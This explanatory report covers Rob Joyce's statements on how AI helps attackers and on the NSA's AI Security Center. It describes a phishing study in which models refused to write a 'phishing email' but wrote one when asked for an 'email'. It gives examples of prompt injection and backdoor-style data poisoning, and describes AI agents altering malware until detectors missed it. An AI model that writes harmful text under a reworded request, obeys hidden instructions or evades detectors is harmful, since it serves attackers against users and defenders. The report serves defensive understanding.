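# Rob Joyce on AI-enabled hacking and the NSA AI Security Center

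## Who is Rob Joyce, and what experience lies behind his views on AI?

Rob Joyce is an American cybersecurity specialist who worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) from 1989 to March 2024. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive computer systems. From 2013 to 2017, Joyce ran Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. In 2021 he became the agency's Director of Cybersecurity, responsible for keeping foreign hackers out. He has spoken publicly since 2023 about how artificial intelligence helps hackers, first as an official and later as a private consultant, and has grown much more worried over that time.

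People listen to Joyce partly because hardly anyone with his background speaks openly. In *Rob Joyce leaving NSA at the end of March*, CyberScoop described him as one of the federal government's most experienced cybersecurity experts and noted how public a figure he had become for someone at such a secretive agency.

Joyce trained as an electrical engineer and made his career in attacking and defending networks; he is not an AI researcher. He is well placed to say which parts of a break-in require the most effort from attackers, and so where a new tool would help them, but he is less qualified to judge how quickly AI itself will improve.

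### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA has two jobs, defense and signals intelligence, which is the collection of foreign communications and data. The agency's director also serves as National Manager for National Security Systems, the computers that carry classified information or that the armed forces use to fight. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out this role.

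The two jobs conflict over vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use. If the NSA finds one in a popular product, it could use the flaw to spy on a foreign ministry, but every American business that runs the product is exposed to the same flaw. The government settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several departments decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for intelligence and military use. Joyce helped revise that process in 2017, while working at the White House. In *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce*, the transcript of an April 2023 event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, he said that the default is overwhelmingly to disclose, but he gave no figures.

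Joyce had moved between the NSA's defensive and offensive sides before. According to the biography for his 2016 talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, he was deputy director of the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm at the time, before he became chief of TAO in April 2013. The NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Retirement of Cybersecurity Director* (2024) gives the later dates. He was White House Cybersecurity Coordinator from March 2017 to May 2018, and also acting Homeland Security Adviser in April and May 2018. He then represented the NSA in London, took over the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2021, and retired on 31 March 2024 after 34 years at the agency.

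The NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate was still new when Joyce took charge of it. The NSA created it in 2019 to bring foreign intelligence and cyber defense together, as Security Magazine reported in *NSA to Launch Cybersecurity Directorate* (2019). Its task was to prevent and eradicate threats to national security systems and to the companies that supply the military. The reasoning was that the NSA's spies see foreign hackers' tools and methods, but private companies own most of the networks those hackers attack, so the agency's knowledge protects very little unless the agency shares it.

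The directorate passes such knowledge on through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. At the CSIS event, Joyce explained that an NSA analyst who knows how a Russian group works sits down with a company's analyst who can see what is happening on that company's systems. The NSA shares what it knows but removes any trace of how it found out, because the people who have to act on the information mostly lack security clearances. The company can then protect its customers, perhaps a billion devices at once, and report related activity that the NSA would never have seen. The center started with one company and, a little over two years later, in April 2023, was working with about 300, all of them volunteers. Joyce described his own remit as narrower than that of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which looks after civilian federal agencies and critical infrastructure.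 He was still running the directorate in September 2023, when General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center.

Much of this has changed since he left. In July 2026 the NSA gave its hacking unit back the name Tailored Access Operations, which it had dropped after a reorganization begun in 2016, according to The Record's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report of a larger restructuring into five new organizations, including one for cybersecurity and another for AI. The directorate and the Collaboration Center got new heads in 2026, as Nextgov reported in *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026). Joyce's account of how state hackers work comes from first-hand experience, but he is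 a weaker source on what the NSA knows or does about AI today.

### How a break-in works

In January 2016, while he still ran TAO, Joyce spoke at Enigma, a security conference held by the computing association USENIX, about how network owners could make his work harder. He divided an intrusion into six stages, described in The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) and Ferran's *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (2016).

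An attack begins with reconnaissance. The attackers learn who the important people are, which email accounts matter and how far the network extends. They look for parts of it that the owner has forgotten, such as an employee's home computer, a device brought to the office, or heating and ventilation controllers. Cloud providers are another possible way in, since a company that stores its data with one depends on that provider's security.

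The attacker then gains entry, a step Joyce called initial exploitation, often by tricking someone. Phishing messages, for example, get people to give up passwords or run harmful software. Joyce named malicious email attachments, infected websites and removable media such as USB sticks among the main ways in. A USB stick can carry harmful software even to a computer that has no network connection.

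The other way in is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue an update, called a patch, to remove it, but the patch protects only the customers who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which customers have no patch to install yet, usually because the maker does not know the flaw exists.

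The attackers may lose their first foothold if the machine restarts or a password changes. They therefore establish persistence, for instance by making their software start automatically or by subverting a program that already runs on the machine. They then install small tools that prepare the way for larger ones.

They then move laterally, from computer to computer, because they rarely land where they need to be. Joyce told the audience that little frustrates his people more than being inside a network and knowing where their target is, but having no path to it. Administrators' passwords left in scripts give them a path. Network segmentation blocks such paths by dividing the network into parts with barriers between them.

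The sixth stage is to collect the data and take it out of the victim's network. TAO exists for espionage, so Joyce's list ended with theft, but attackers can also use the same access for destruction. The Record credits TAO with helping to make Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. Criminals more often lock the victim's files and demand a ransom.

### Patience, knowledge and old flaws

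In Joyce's account, state hackers succeed far more through persistence than brilliance: "We'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in." He warned that no weakness is too small for them to try, and that even a defense switched off briefly gives an opening to an attacker who happens to be watching. In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, Schneier (2016) relayed a colleague's observation that the days between a flaw's discovery and its patch are a similar opening.

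His other theme was knowledge of the target. He said TAO often knew a network better than the people who designed and ran it. Owners tend to think of the network they meant to build, while attackers study the one that exists, including its unregistered devices and neglected machines. His main advice was therefore that owners should know everything connected to their networks.

NSA teams also test friendly networks and give the owners a report of what they find. Joyce said in the talk that when a team returned two years later, it first tried the holes from the old report, and a surprising number were still open. He urged companies to automate patching. He thought zero-days were overrated, because routes other than zero-days are easier, less risky and often more productive. Persistence and focus are enough to get into a large corporate network, he said, without the "master skeleton key" that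 many people imagine states have. Zero-days are riskier because a defender who catches one in use can report it to the maker, and the attacker then loses a costly asset.

Joyce's point applies less to harder targets than to the big corporate networks he was talking about, which offer thousands of ways in. Stuxnet, as Ferran notes, used four zero-days. Joyce also had an institutional reason to play down zero-days, since the NSA was keeping some for itself. He said it held very few, which no outsider could check. Even a small store can do great harm if it leaks. In August 2016, seven months after the talk, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to advertise stolen NSA hacking tools. One of the exploits, EternalBlue, was used in the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which The Record says infected 200,000 organizations in 150 countries.

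Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, found the talk full of good information but unsurprising. He wondered why the NSA had allowed it, since the agency presumably did not want its own targets to become harder to hack. He guessed that the NSA thought it was so advanced that the advice would slow down Russian and Chinese hackers but barely affect its own. "Or, at least, that's what the NSA wants us to believe," he added. That suspicion is fair, but it concerns the agency's motives more than the advice, which matched what most specialists recommended.

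The talk explains much of what Joyce later said about AI, although AI was not its subject. If he was right, breaking into a large organization mostly takes labor: reading, probing, waiting, and retrying holes that nobody has closed. A machine that could do this work with little human effort would help attackers even if it never found a new flaw. If machines could also find zero-days with little effort, attackers would have one less reason to avoid using zero-days.

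### His interests today

Joyce now earns his living in the market his warnings are about. He founded a consultancy, Joyce Cyber LLC, after leaving the NSA. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Convening to Act* (2025) lists him in board or advisory roles with OpenAI, Microsoft, the consulting firm PwC and DataTribe, which invests in young cybersecurity companies. The speakers' bureau Leading Authorities offers him for keynotes on AI and cyber defense. On the Joyce Cyber website, he has posted work written with PwC, some of it on AI agents, and with World Wide Technology, a technology services company.

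When OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the company said that Joyce already advised it on security and that it would consult him to support the committee's work (OpenAI, 2024). He was not a committee member, and some accounts overstate his tie to the company. Nakasone, by contrast, joined both the board and the committee that June.

These firms benefit when executives worry about AI-enabled hacking. PwC sells advice on cyber risk, Microsoft sells security products, and Joyce Cyber's posts describe OpenAI's Codex as one of the tools that find software flaws before attackers do. The incentives are mixed, though, because OpenAI also makes the kind of model that hackers might misuse, and some of Joyce's sharpest warnings, in April 2026, were about a model from its competitor Anthropic.

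A reader can partly judge whether Joyce's commercial ties shape his advice by comparing it with what he said in 2016, when he drew a government salary and had nothing to sell. Much of the advice is the same. A Joyce Cyber post of April 2026 recommends network segmentation and an accurate inventory of an organization's assets, both of which would have been familiar to him or his audience at Enigma. His commercial ties cannot explain advice he gave before he had them. The same post, which summarizes an industry briefing to which Joyce contributed, also calls for companies to make the use of AI agents mandatory. That recommendation is new and suits the firms he advises, so it needs support from people who do not stand to gain. His forecasts of how soon attackers will have the strongest tools call for the same caution, because predicting an early date also gives companies a reason to hire consultants.

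## What did Joyce say AI would do for hackers while he was at the NSA?

In several talks between April 2023 and March 2024, his last year at the NSA, Joyce said he expected AI to make hackers faster and more convincing but not to replace them. He thought that, for the time being, it helped defenders more than attackers. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT were new then, and there was little public evidence of how hackers were using them.

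### His remarks from April 2023 to March 2024

At the CSIS event on 11 April 2023, Joyce said AI would "optimize the workflow" and make the hackers who used it "much more effective", but would "certainly not" replace them "in the near term", according to the CSIS transcript. He shared the worry of the host, James Lewis, that ChatGPT would write better phishing messages. But he said AI would not automate every attack on organizations within a year, and that nobody could hand it a piece of software and have it find all the zero-days. He also assumed that foreign spies would try to steal American AI models.

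He sounded more urgent that spring at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering. "Buckle up," he told the audience, predicting that a year later there would be "a bunch of examples of where it's been weaponized", Cybersecurity Dive reported. InformationWeek's *NSA Gives Assessment of Cyber Threats from Russia, China, and AI* quoted him as expecting AI to "reduce the cycle time and the dwell time of attackers". Dwell time is how long intruders spend inside a network, so reducing it gives defenders less time to notice them. At a government summit held by the security company CrowdStrike, he said that AI would speed up the threat but was "not going to generate the threat itself", according to The CyberWire.

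On 9 January 2024, at a cybersecurity conference at Fordham University in New York, Joyce said the NSA had seen criminals and foreign intelligence officers using commercial chatbots. According to Fordham Now, the university's news site, he said hackers were using AI to write better English to their victims, and "less capable people" had begun to use it to guide the technical side of a hack.

Press accounts differ on how much that guidance helped. Reuters' *AI advances risk facilitating cyber crime, top US officials say* (2024) paraphrased him as saying that these people were running operations they could not have managed alone. He was more guarded in ITPro's *NSA: Benefits of generative AI in cyber security will outweigh the bad* (2024), where he said that AI "isn't the super tool that can make someone who's incompetent actually capable". The two accounts are compatible if he meant that AI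 helps weak hackers but not incompetent ones. TechRadar's *AI is helping China-backed hackers but it's also helping to hunt them* (2024) went further, reporting that AI was helping Chinese groups slip past firewalls. The remarks it quoted do not support that, and it gave no example from Joyce of a recent attack that used AI.

Joyce gave his last assessment in office at a farewell briefing for reporters in March 2024, almost a year after the RSA forecast. The Cipher Brief's *How AI is Helping the U.S. Unravel China's Dangerous Hacking Operation* quotes him as saying of attackers' use of AI, "We're seeing more promise than impact at this point."

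### Fluent English

Many criminals and state hackers write English as a second language, so people learned to treat clumsy grammar and misspellings as signs of phishing. This was useful because attackers had to find a good writer to avoid those errors. A chatbot can now fix them for almost nothing, in many languages, so anyone who still relies on the old rule may trust a fraud because it is well written. Joyce also expected chatbots to help with longer deceptions, such as keeping up a conversation with the target or building a back story for a false identity.

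Joyce did not think good judgment was enough protection. At CSIS, he said someone who did a little research and tried several times could get even him to click on a bad link. Those steps take work, and a 2024 experiment measured how much of that work AI could do.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person, on 101 people recruited through flyers and email lists at universities. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails were a phishing test. The researchers, who included Bruce Schneier, randomly divided them into four groups and counted how many clicked the link.

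| Group | Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, toned down until it passed email filters | 12% |
| Human expert | One invitation to join a research project, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A personal email to each participant | 54% |
| AI with a human check | The same, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

For the two AI groups, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each participant and wrote a profile, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned into an email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but wrote one when the researchers asked for an "email".

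With about 25 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval around a click rate of 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%. The experiment therefore shows that AI did far better than ordinary spam, but not that it was as good as the expert. The participants had also made the search easier by giving their affiliation and field, and the experiment measured clicks, which are only the first step in a break-in.

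The savings in labor are clearer. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per target when they did the same research and writing by hand for four people. The automated process cost about four cents per email. At those rates, a thousand personalized emails would take a person more than 560 hours, while the tool would produce them for $40.

Good English explains only part of the result. Participants rated the presentation of the AI and expert emails as equally trustworthy, but about 40% of those who answered in the AI groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert's group. Being able to research each victim easily probably matters more than grammar. The sender's address remained a warning sign and was the most common reason for suspicion.

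Joyce expected the same fluency to help foreign propaganda, but the results there have been weaker. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes nine influence operations that used Claude. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most drew little visible response. Most of the operations that reached real audiences had the backing of state radio or television. AI made the text easy to produce but did not bring it readers, although Anthropic shut down some operations before they could build an audience.

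### Faster work for skilled hackers

Skilled hackers spend much of their time on routine work: writing and fixing small programs, reading manuals for unfamiliar equipment, translating documents and sorting stolen data. If a chatbot does an hour of this work in a minute, the same team can attack more targets or finish an attack before anyone notices. Joyce seems to have meant this when he spoke of workflow and cycle time.

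The first detailed public evidence came five weeks after his Fordham talk. On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that they had found five state-linked groups using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes what each had done:

- A Russian military intelligence group researched satellite communications and radar.
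- A North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea and drafted text that was probably for phishing them.
- An Iranian group generated phishing emails, one of them meant to lure prominent feminists to a website, and sought help with hiding from antivirus software.
- One Chinese group refined scripts and asked for help with translation. Another translated technical papers and looked for errors in its code; the model refused when it asked for code that might do harm.

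Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that the models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking. These findings closely matched Joyce's description, but they apply to the models of 2023 and early 2024.

By 2026 some state hackers had handed far more of the work to AI. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If so, they altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognize a hacker's tools, because the hacker then had to make new ones. Anthropic argues that such a group can, at least in theory, rebuild its tools faster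 than defenders can learn to detect them.

Other cases in the report support what Joyce said about dwell time. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took about three hours to gain full control of a company's cloud systems using one developer's stolen credential. In 2023, Joyce said nobody could simply set AI to find zero-days. Since then, a group of Chinese-speaking operators has run a workflow that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month.

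Most of the methods in these cases were old, including stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched devices. AI now supplies much of the persistence that Joyce stressed in 2016, with little effort from the hackers.

### Guidance for less capable hackers

Beginners who get into a network soon meet something unfamiliar, such as an error message or a database they have never used. Before chatbots, they had to study, ask someone or give up. A chatbot can explain the problem and suggest the next command, which is the kind of guidance Joyce described at Fordham.

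The largest body of evidence on this comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's requests to Claude against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. The median user had sought help with 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have suggested a well-funded team.

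They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding together the user's threat profile, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so skilled users were not much more dangerous than the others by this measure.

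Most users still wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds of users, some 560, used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from computer to computer inside a victim's network. Those 54 had much higher risk scores than average. In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues saw more users of low and moderate skill asking for help with live operations.

These figures cover only people Anthropic caught and whose activity it could see in enough detail to classify. They exclude hackers who used another company's models or ran an open model on their own machines. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Its score measures how worrying a case looks, not whether an attack would succeed, and the study has no comparison group of similar hackers working without AI. The study is good evidence of what some attackers ask for, but it cannot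 show how common such attackers are or how much they would have managed unaided.

The September report makes a bolder claim: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Its most striking example is a French-speaking activist who worked alone in the spring of 2026, using AI access stolen from paying customers. He targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, he exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. He also built a search engine for stolen personal data that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name.

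That is a lot for one person, but Anthropic does not establish what he could have done without AI, and he may already have been a capable programmer. The ShinyHunters cases are better evidence that AI helps the unskilled. Those operators often gave the AI a stolen credential and a general goal and left the rest to it, and Anthropic believes that many did not understand the systems they were stealing from. This goes beyond the guidance Joyce described in 2024. He doubted that AI could make an incompetent person capable, but an operator does not need that skill if the AI carries out the attack. Anthropic warns that it chose these cases because they were notable and that they are not typical misuse. They show that such attacks are possible even with models weaker than its best, since none of the hackers used its Fable or Mythos models.

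### Help for defenders

Joyce paired his warnings with a claim that AI also helped his own side. At CSIS he said NSA analysts had more material than they could read, and that software that picked out what mattered would help them even if it was right only 90% of the time. At RSA he saw promise in using AI for "rote things at scale", such as scanning huge numbers of logs, the records computers keep of their activity.

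His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American power, water, transport and communications systems. Joyce explained its methods to a House subcommittee in May 2024, shortly after he retired, in *The Threat to Our Nation's Critical Infrastructure Posed by Cyberattacks* (2024). The hackers used no custom malware for antivirus software to detect. They stole real users' identities and sometimes created new accounts, which specialists call "living off the land". Because they were preparing for sabotage, they did not set off alarms for large amounts of data leaving a network.

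An intruder using a stolen account tends to behave differently from its owner, for example by logging in at odd hours or connecting to machines the owner never uses. Software that has learned the normal pattern from past logs can flag such behavior for a person to check. It will also flag an engineer working late to fix a fault, so its value depends on how many false alarms it raises, and Joyce gave no figures on that.

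ITPro quoted Joyce as saying that AI was "absolutely making us better at finding malicious activity". The idea that the benefits would "outweigh" the harm comes from ITPro's headline, and the quotations it gives don't compare defenders with attackers. Fordham Now quoted a stronger claim, that AI was "absolutely an advantage for the defense", but he limited it to "the near term". He was also comparing different technologies. The attackers he described used chatbots, while the defenders' tools he described mostly looked for unusual patterns in data, which does not require a chatbot.

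It is unclear how much AI contributed to the Volt Typhoon investigation. The Cipher Brief reported from the March 2024 briefing that the government had used AI to uncover some of the intrusions, though Joyce said officials were still finding victims. In his written testimony two months later, he credited the discovery to foreign intelligence combined with what private companies could see on their networks, and did not mention AI.

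## How did the NSA set out to protect American AI from theft and tampering, and what was Joyce's part?

While Joyce was warning about AI-enabled hacking, the NSA was also preparing for attacks on AI itself. On 28 September 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced an AI Security Center in a talk at the National Press Club in Washington. An NSA study had just identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

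Nakasone said the United States led in AI but should not take that lead for granted. He said adversaries would seek to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*).

### What the Center does

The Center brought together the NSA's existing work on AI security. Its staff were to study foreign intelligence for signs of how adversaries attack AI, find weaknesses in AI systems, and develop best practices and ways of testing for risk. They were mainly to serve the owners of national security systems and the companies that supply the military.

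Nakasone placed the AI Security Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where NSA analysts already traded information with private companies. Private companies build the leading AI models, so the NSA can do little to protect those models without the companies' cooperation. Outsiders can judge little of the AI Security Center's work beyond the guidance it publishes.

### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

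Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Each verb covers a different kind of attack. The Center has since been renamed, but its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, still uses the phrase.

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the examples a model learns from in order to change what it learns. Suppose a company trains a model to recognize malware, using files from the internet. An attacker plants malware samples that contain an unusual string of characters and are labeled "safe". The model learns to trust any file with that string, which the attacker then adds to new malware. Because the model works normally on everything else, the company may not notice. The effect of poisoned data is spread through the whole model, so the company may have to retrain it instead of patching it like ordinary software.

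A well-trained model can still do the wrong thing if someone manipulates its input. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a user might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to summarize the day's email, and one of the emails might contain an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to them. The agent receives both the user's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which to obey.

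Models also sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so a patient user may extract private records by asking the right questions. A thief who breaks into the developer's network can steal the model itself by copying its weights, the numbers set during training.

The NSA treats AI security as an extension of secure software development. Developers have to protect the training data, the training tools, the finished model and the surrounding network.

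### Joyce's part

Joyce was the NSA's Director of Cybersecurity when Nakasone made the announcement, and the Collaboration Center was part of his directorate. The AI Security Center therefore began under him, but it is unclear how much he did to create it. Clark and the Associated Press quoted only Nakasone, and neither reported who had proposed the Center. Joyce seems to have said little about it in public, then or since. His Joyce Cyber posts from 2025 and 2026 deal with AI agents, software flaws and foreign hackers.

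Joyce's clearest statement on securing AI came two months after the announcement, when the NSA and its partners published guidelines for developers. In the press release, NSA (2023), he wished he could "rewind time and bake security into the start of the internet", and said AI offered that opportunity now. He had made a similar complaint about cloud computing at the CSIS event in April 2023, saying that providers had often set up their services for ease of use, so customers needed expert knowledge to lock them down.

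The comparison with the early internet was somewhat optimistic. Developers can decide early who is allowed to access the training data or the weights, but prompt injection is harder to prevent by design because it exploits how language models process text.

### Guidance that companies may ignore

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA wrote the November 2023 document, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, with the NSA and other partners. They divided the work into four stages:

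- **Design:** Developers should work out how someone might attack the system. ExecutiveGov (2023) adds that they should weigh the strengths and weaknesses of different models, including their training data, their complexity and how well they suit the task.
- **Development:** They should know where their data, software and other components come from.
- **Deployment:** They should protect the model and the computers it runs on.
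- **Operation:** They should maintain the system once people are using it, and update the model safely.

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held principles. That description is fair, but AI companies may need this old advice. Joyce had argued in 2016 that state hackers mostly get in through neglected machines and known flaws, and a spy looking for model weights can get in the same way.

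The NSA issued the Center's first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on 15 April 2024, two weeks after Joyce retired. The press release, NSA (2024), quoted his successor, Dave Luber. The Center led the work, with the FBI, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain as partners.

This guidance is mainly for organizations that run AI systems they did not build, such as a military supplier that installs another company's model. These customers usually cannot inspect the training data or change how the developer works, so the agencies focused on what customers control. They advised customers to secure the computers and network around the model, test the model before use, limit who can access it, store the weights separately and watch for odd behavior. Developers that also run their own models can apply the same advice.

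Neither document binds private companies. At the CSIS event, Joyce had expressed frustration with companies that refused to fix a known flaw, because "we can't mandate the cybersecurity there". The NSA could not publish such a flaw either, since that would alert attackers while customers had no patch. It relied on pressure from other parts of government.

The guidance therefore depends on companies seeing an advantage in it. The Pentagon could require its contractors to follow it, but a company that sells only to the public can ignore it.

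### The Center since 2024

The Center's later guidance has followed changes in how people use AI. In May 2025 it published joint advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems, according to the NSA. In 2026 the focus moved to agents. The NSA joined an Australian-led group in April in urging organizations to adopt agents carefully, and on 20 May the Center issued its own guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Those connections make prompt injection more dangerous, because an agent with the right tools could follow a hidden instruction to delete files or send them to the attacker, while a chatbot might only give a bad answer.

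On 20 October 2026 the Center, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology released advice on preparing for and handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to the NSA's announcement. By then the Center was called the Super Intelligence Security Center. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the campaign President Trump had begun in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Center still deals with the same technology, and its web page gives the old definition of AI security with the new term substituted.

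The NSA's reorganization could matter more. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the new organizations should be fully working by January, but that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear. The AI Security Center is part of the Collaboration Center, so its place in the agency is also uncertain.

### Joyce on the theft of AI

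In April 2023, before the Center existed, an audience member at the CSIS event asked Joyce whether the NSA had seen more attempts to steal from American AI companies such as OpenAI. He said he could not discuss specific threats, but that China and others had gone after every important American industrial advance, from new materials to batteries. He therefore saw no reason to doubt that they were trying to get AI models too, "bypassing all the investment". He expected China to use both human spies and hackers to catch up where America led.

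This was a reasonable inference, but he offered no evidence that anyone had stolen a model. He made a stronger claim two years later. On 5 March 2025 he testified about Chinese hacking to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party at its hearing *End the Typhoons* (2025). In his written statement, *Testimony by Rob Joyce* (2025), he accused Chinese state hackers of stealing "the innovations of technological research" but did not mention AI. Two days later, in a post about the hearing, *Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Hearing 3/5/2025* (2025), he wrote that thefts from American businesses, universities and government agencies had "fueled China's rapid advancements in military technology and artificial intelligence".

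The post gives no example and does not separate the effect of theft from that of China's own research. Joyce had said at CSIS in 2023 that China was investing heavily in AI and had so many researchers that "they're going to get good at it".

A former CIA officer told senators about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. Better defenses against foreign hackers do not stop an employee who already has permission to see the files.

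Joyce proposed three remedies to the committee, all of them for Chinese hacking in general:

- **Deterrence:** The United States should make hacking cost China more than it gains. He listed offensive cyber operations, sanctions, indictments, diplomatic pressure and export controls, and wanted the government to share more intelligence with companies and allies.
- **Stronger defenses:** Organizations should patch known flaws, and software makers should leave fewer of them. He wanted routers from the Chinese manufacturer TP-Link removed from American networks. He also warned that plans to dismiss government employees still on probation would "destroy a pipeline of top talent" at the NSA.
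- **Resilience:** Organizations should prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly.

The first two could make AI harder or more expensive to steal. Resilience helps much more against sabotage than against theft, because a company can restore a damaged model from a backup but cannot take a stolen copy back.

### Copying a model without breaking in

Joyce spoke in 2023 of rivals "getting those models". The most direct way to get a model is to copy its weights. A thief with the weights and enough computers can run the model privately, where its developer cannot watch for misuse or close an account, and can train it further to remove its safeguards.

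Stealing a model is difficult because the thief has to get into the developer's network, reach the right storage and move a very large file. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Developers can limit access to the storage and set alarms for large transfers.

Distillation doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines it as training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to replicate the other's knowledge and capabilities. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

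Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described an influential version of distillation in 2015. They trained a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigned to every possible answer. If the teacher rates a picture as 90% likely to show a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a car, the student learns the right answer and also that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

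A rival company usually sees only the teacher model's finished text. It sends the teacher many questions that target the skills it wants, such as programming, saves the answers, and adjusts its own model until it tends to produce similar ones. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described attacks that involve millions of queries.

Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because the rival never accesses them. Distillation also fits poorly with the Center's idea of a system "revealing the wrong thing", because the developer may be happy to sell each answer. The harm comes from a rival collecting so many answers and using them to build a competing model.

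In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mainly China-based groups of large distillation campaigns. He said the resulting models did not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He was concerned that they were similar, cheaper and could lack the originals' safeguards.

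### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

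The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* noted. They objected to the campaigns' scale and methods. Just Security described fraudulent accounts and efforts to get around defenses in campaigns that came to light in February 2026.

PC Gamer reported that China's embassy had called the April accusations "pure slander". The embassy was responding to the White House memo, so its reply does not address the details in the September advisory.

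The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. But distillation cannot explain all of China's progress in AI, since a company still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own to train.

Just Security points out that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improves a Chinese model. A good test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American outputs and one without, but only the Chinese companies could run it. The number of tokens they collected doesn't measure how much their models improved.

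American companies can look for suspicious accounts, block them and limit each customer's queries. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies had had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse and had to balance prevention against easy access to their products. Stricter checks would slow down honest customers, some of whom send millions of queries for ordinary reasons. ASIS International reported that the White House plans to tell companies about the campaigns it detects and help them coordinate their defenses. Joyce's Collaboration Center was built on similar exchanges of information, which would help here because a group that one company blocks can open accounts with another.

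## Why did Joyce come to think that AI favors attackers, and is he right?

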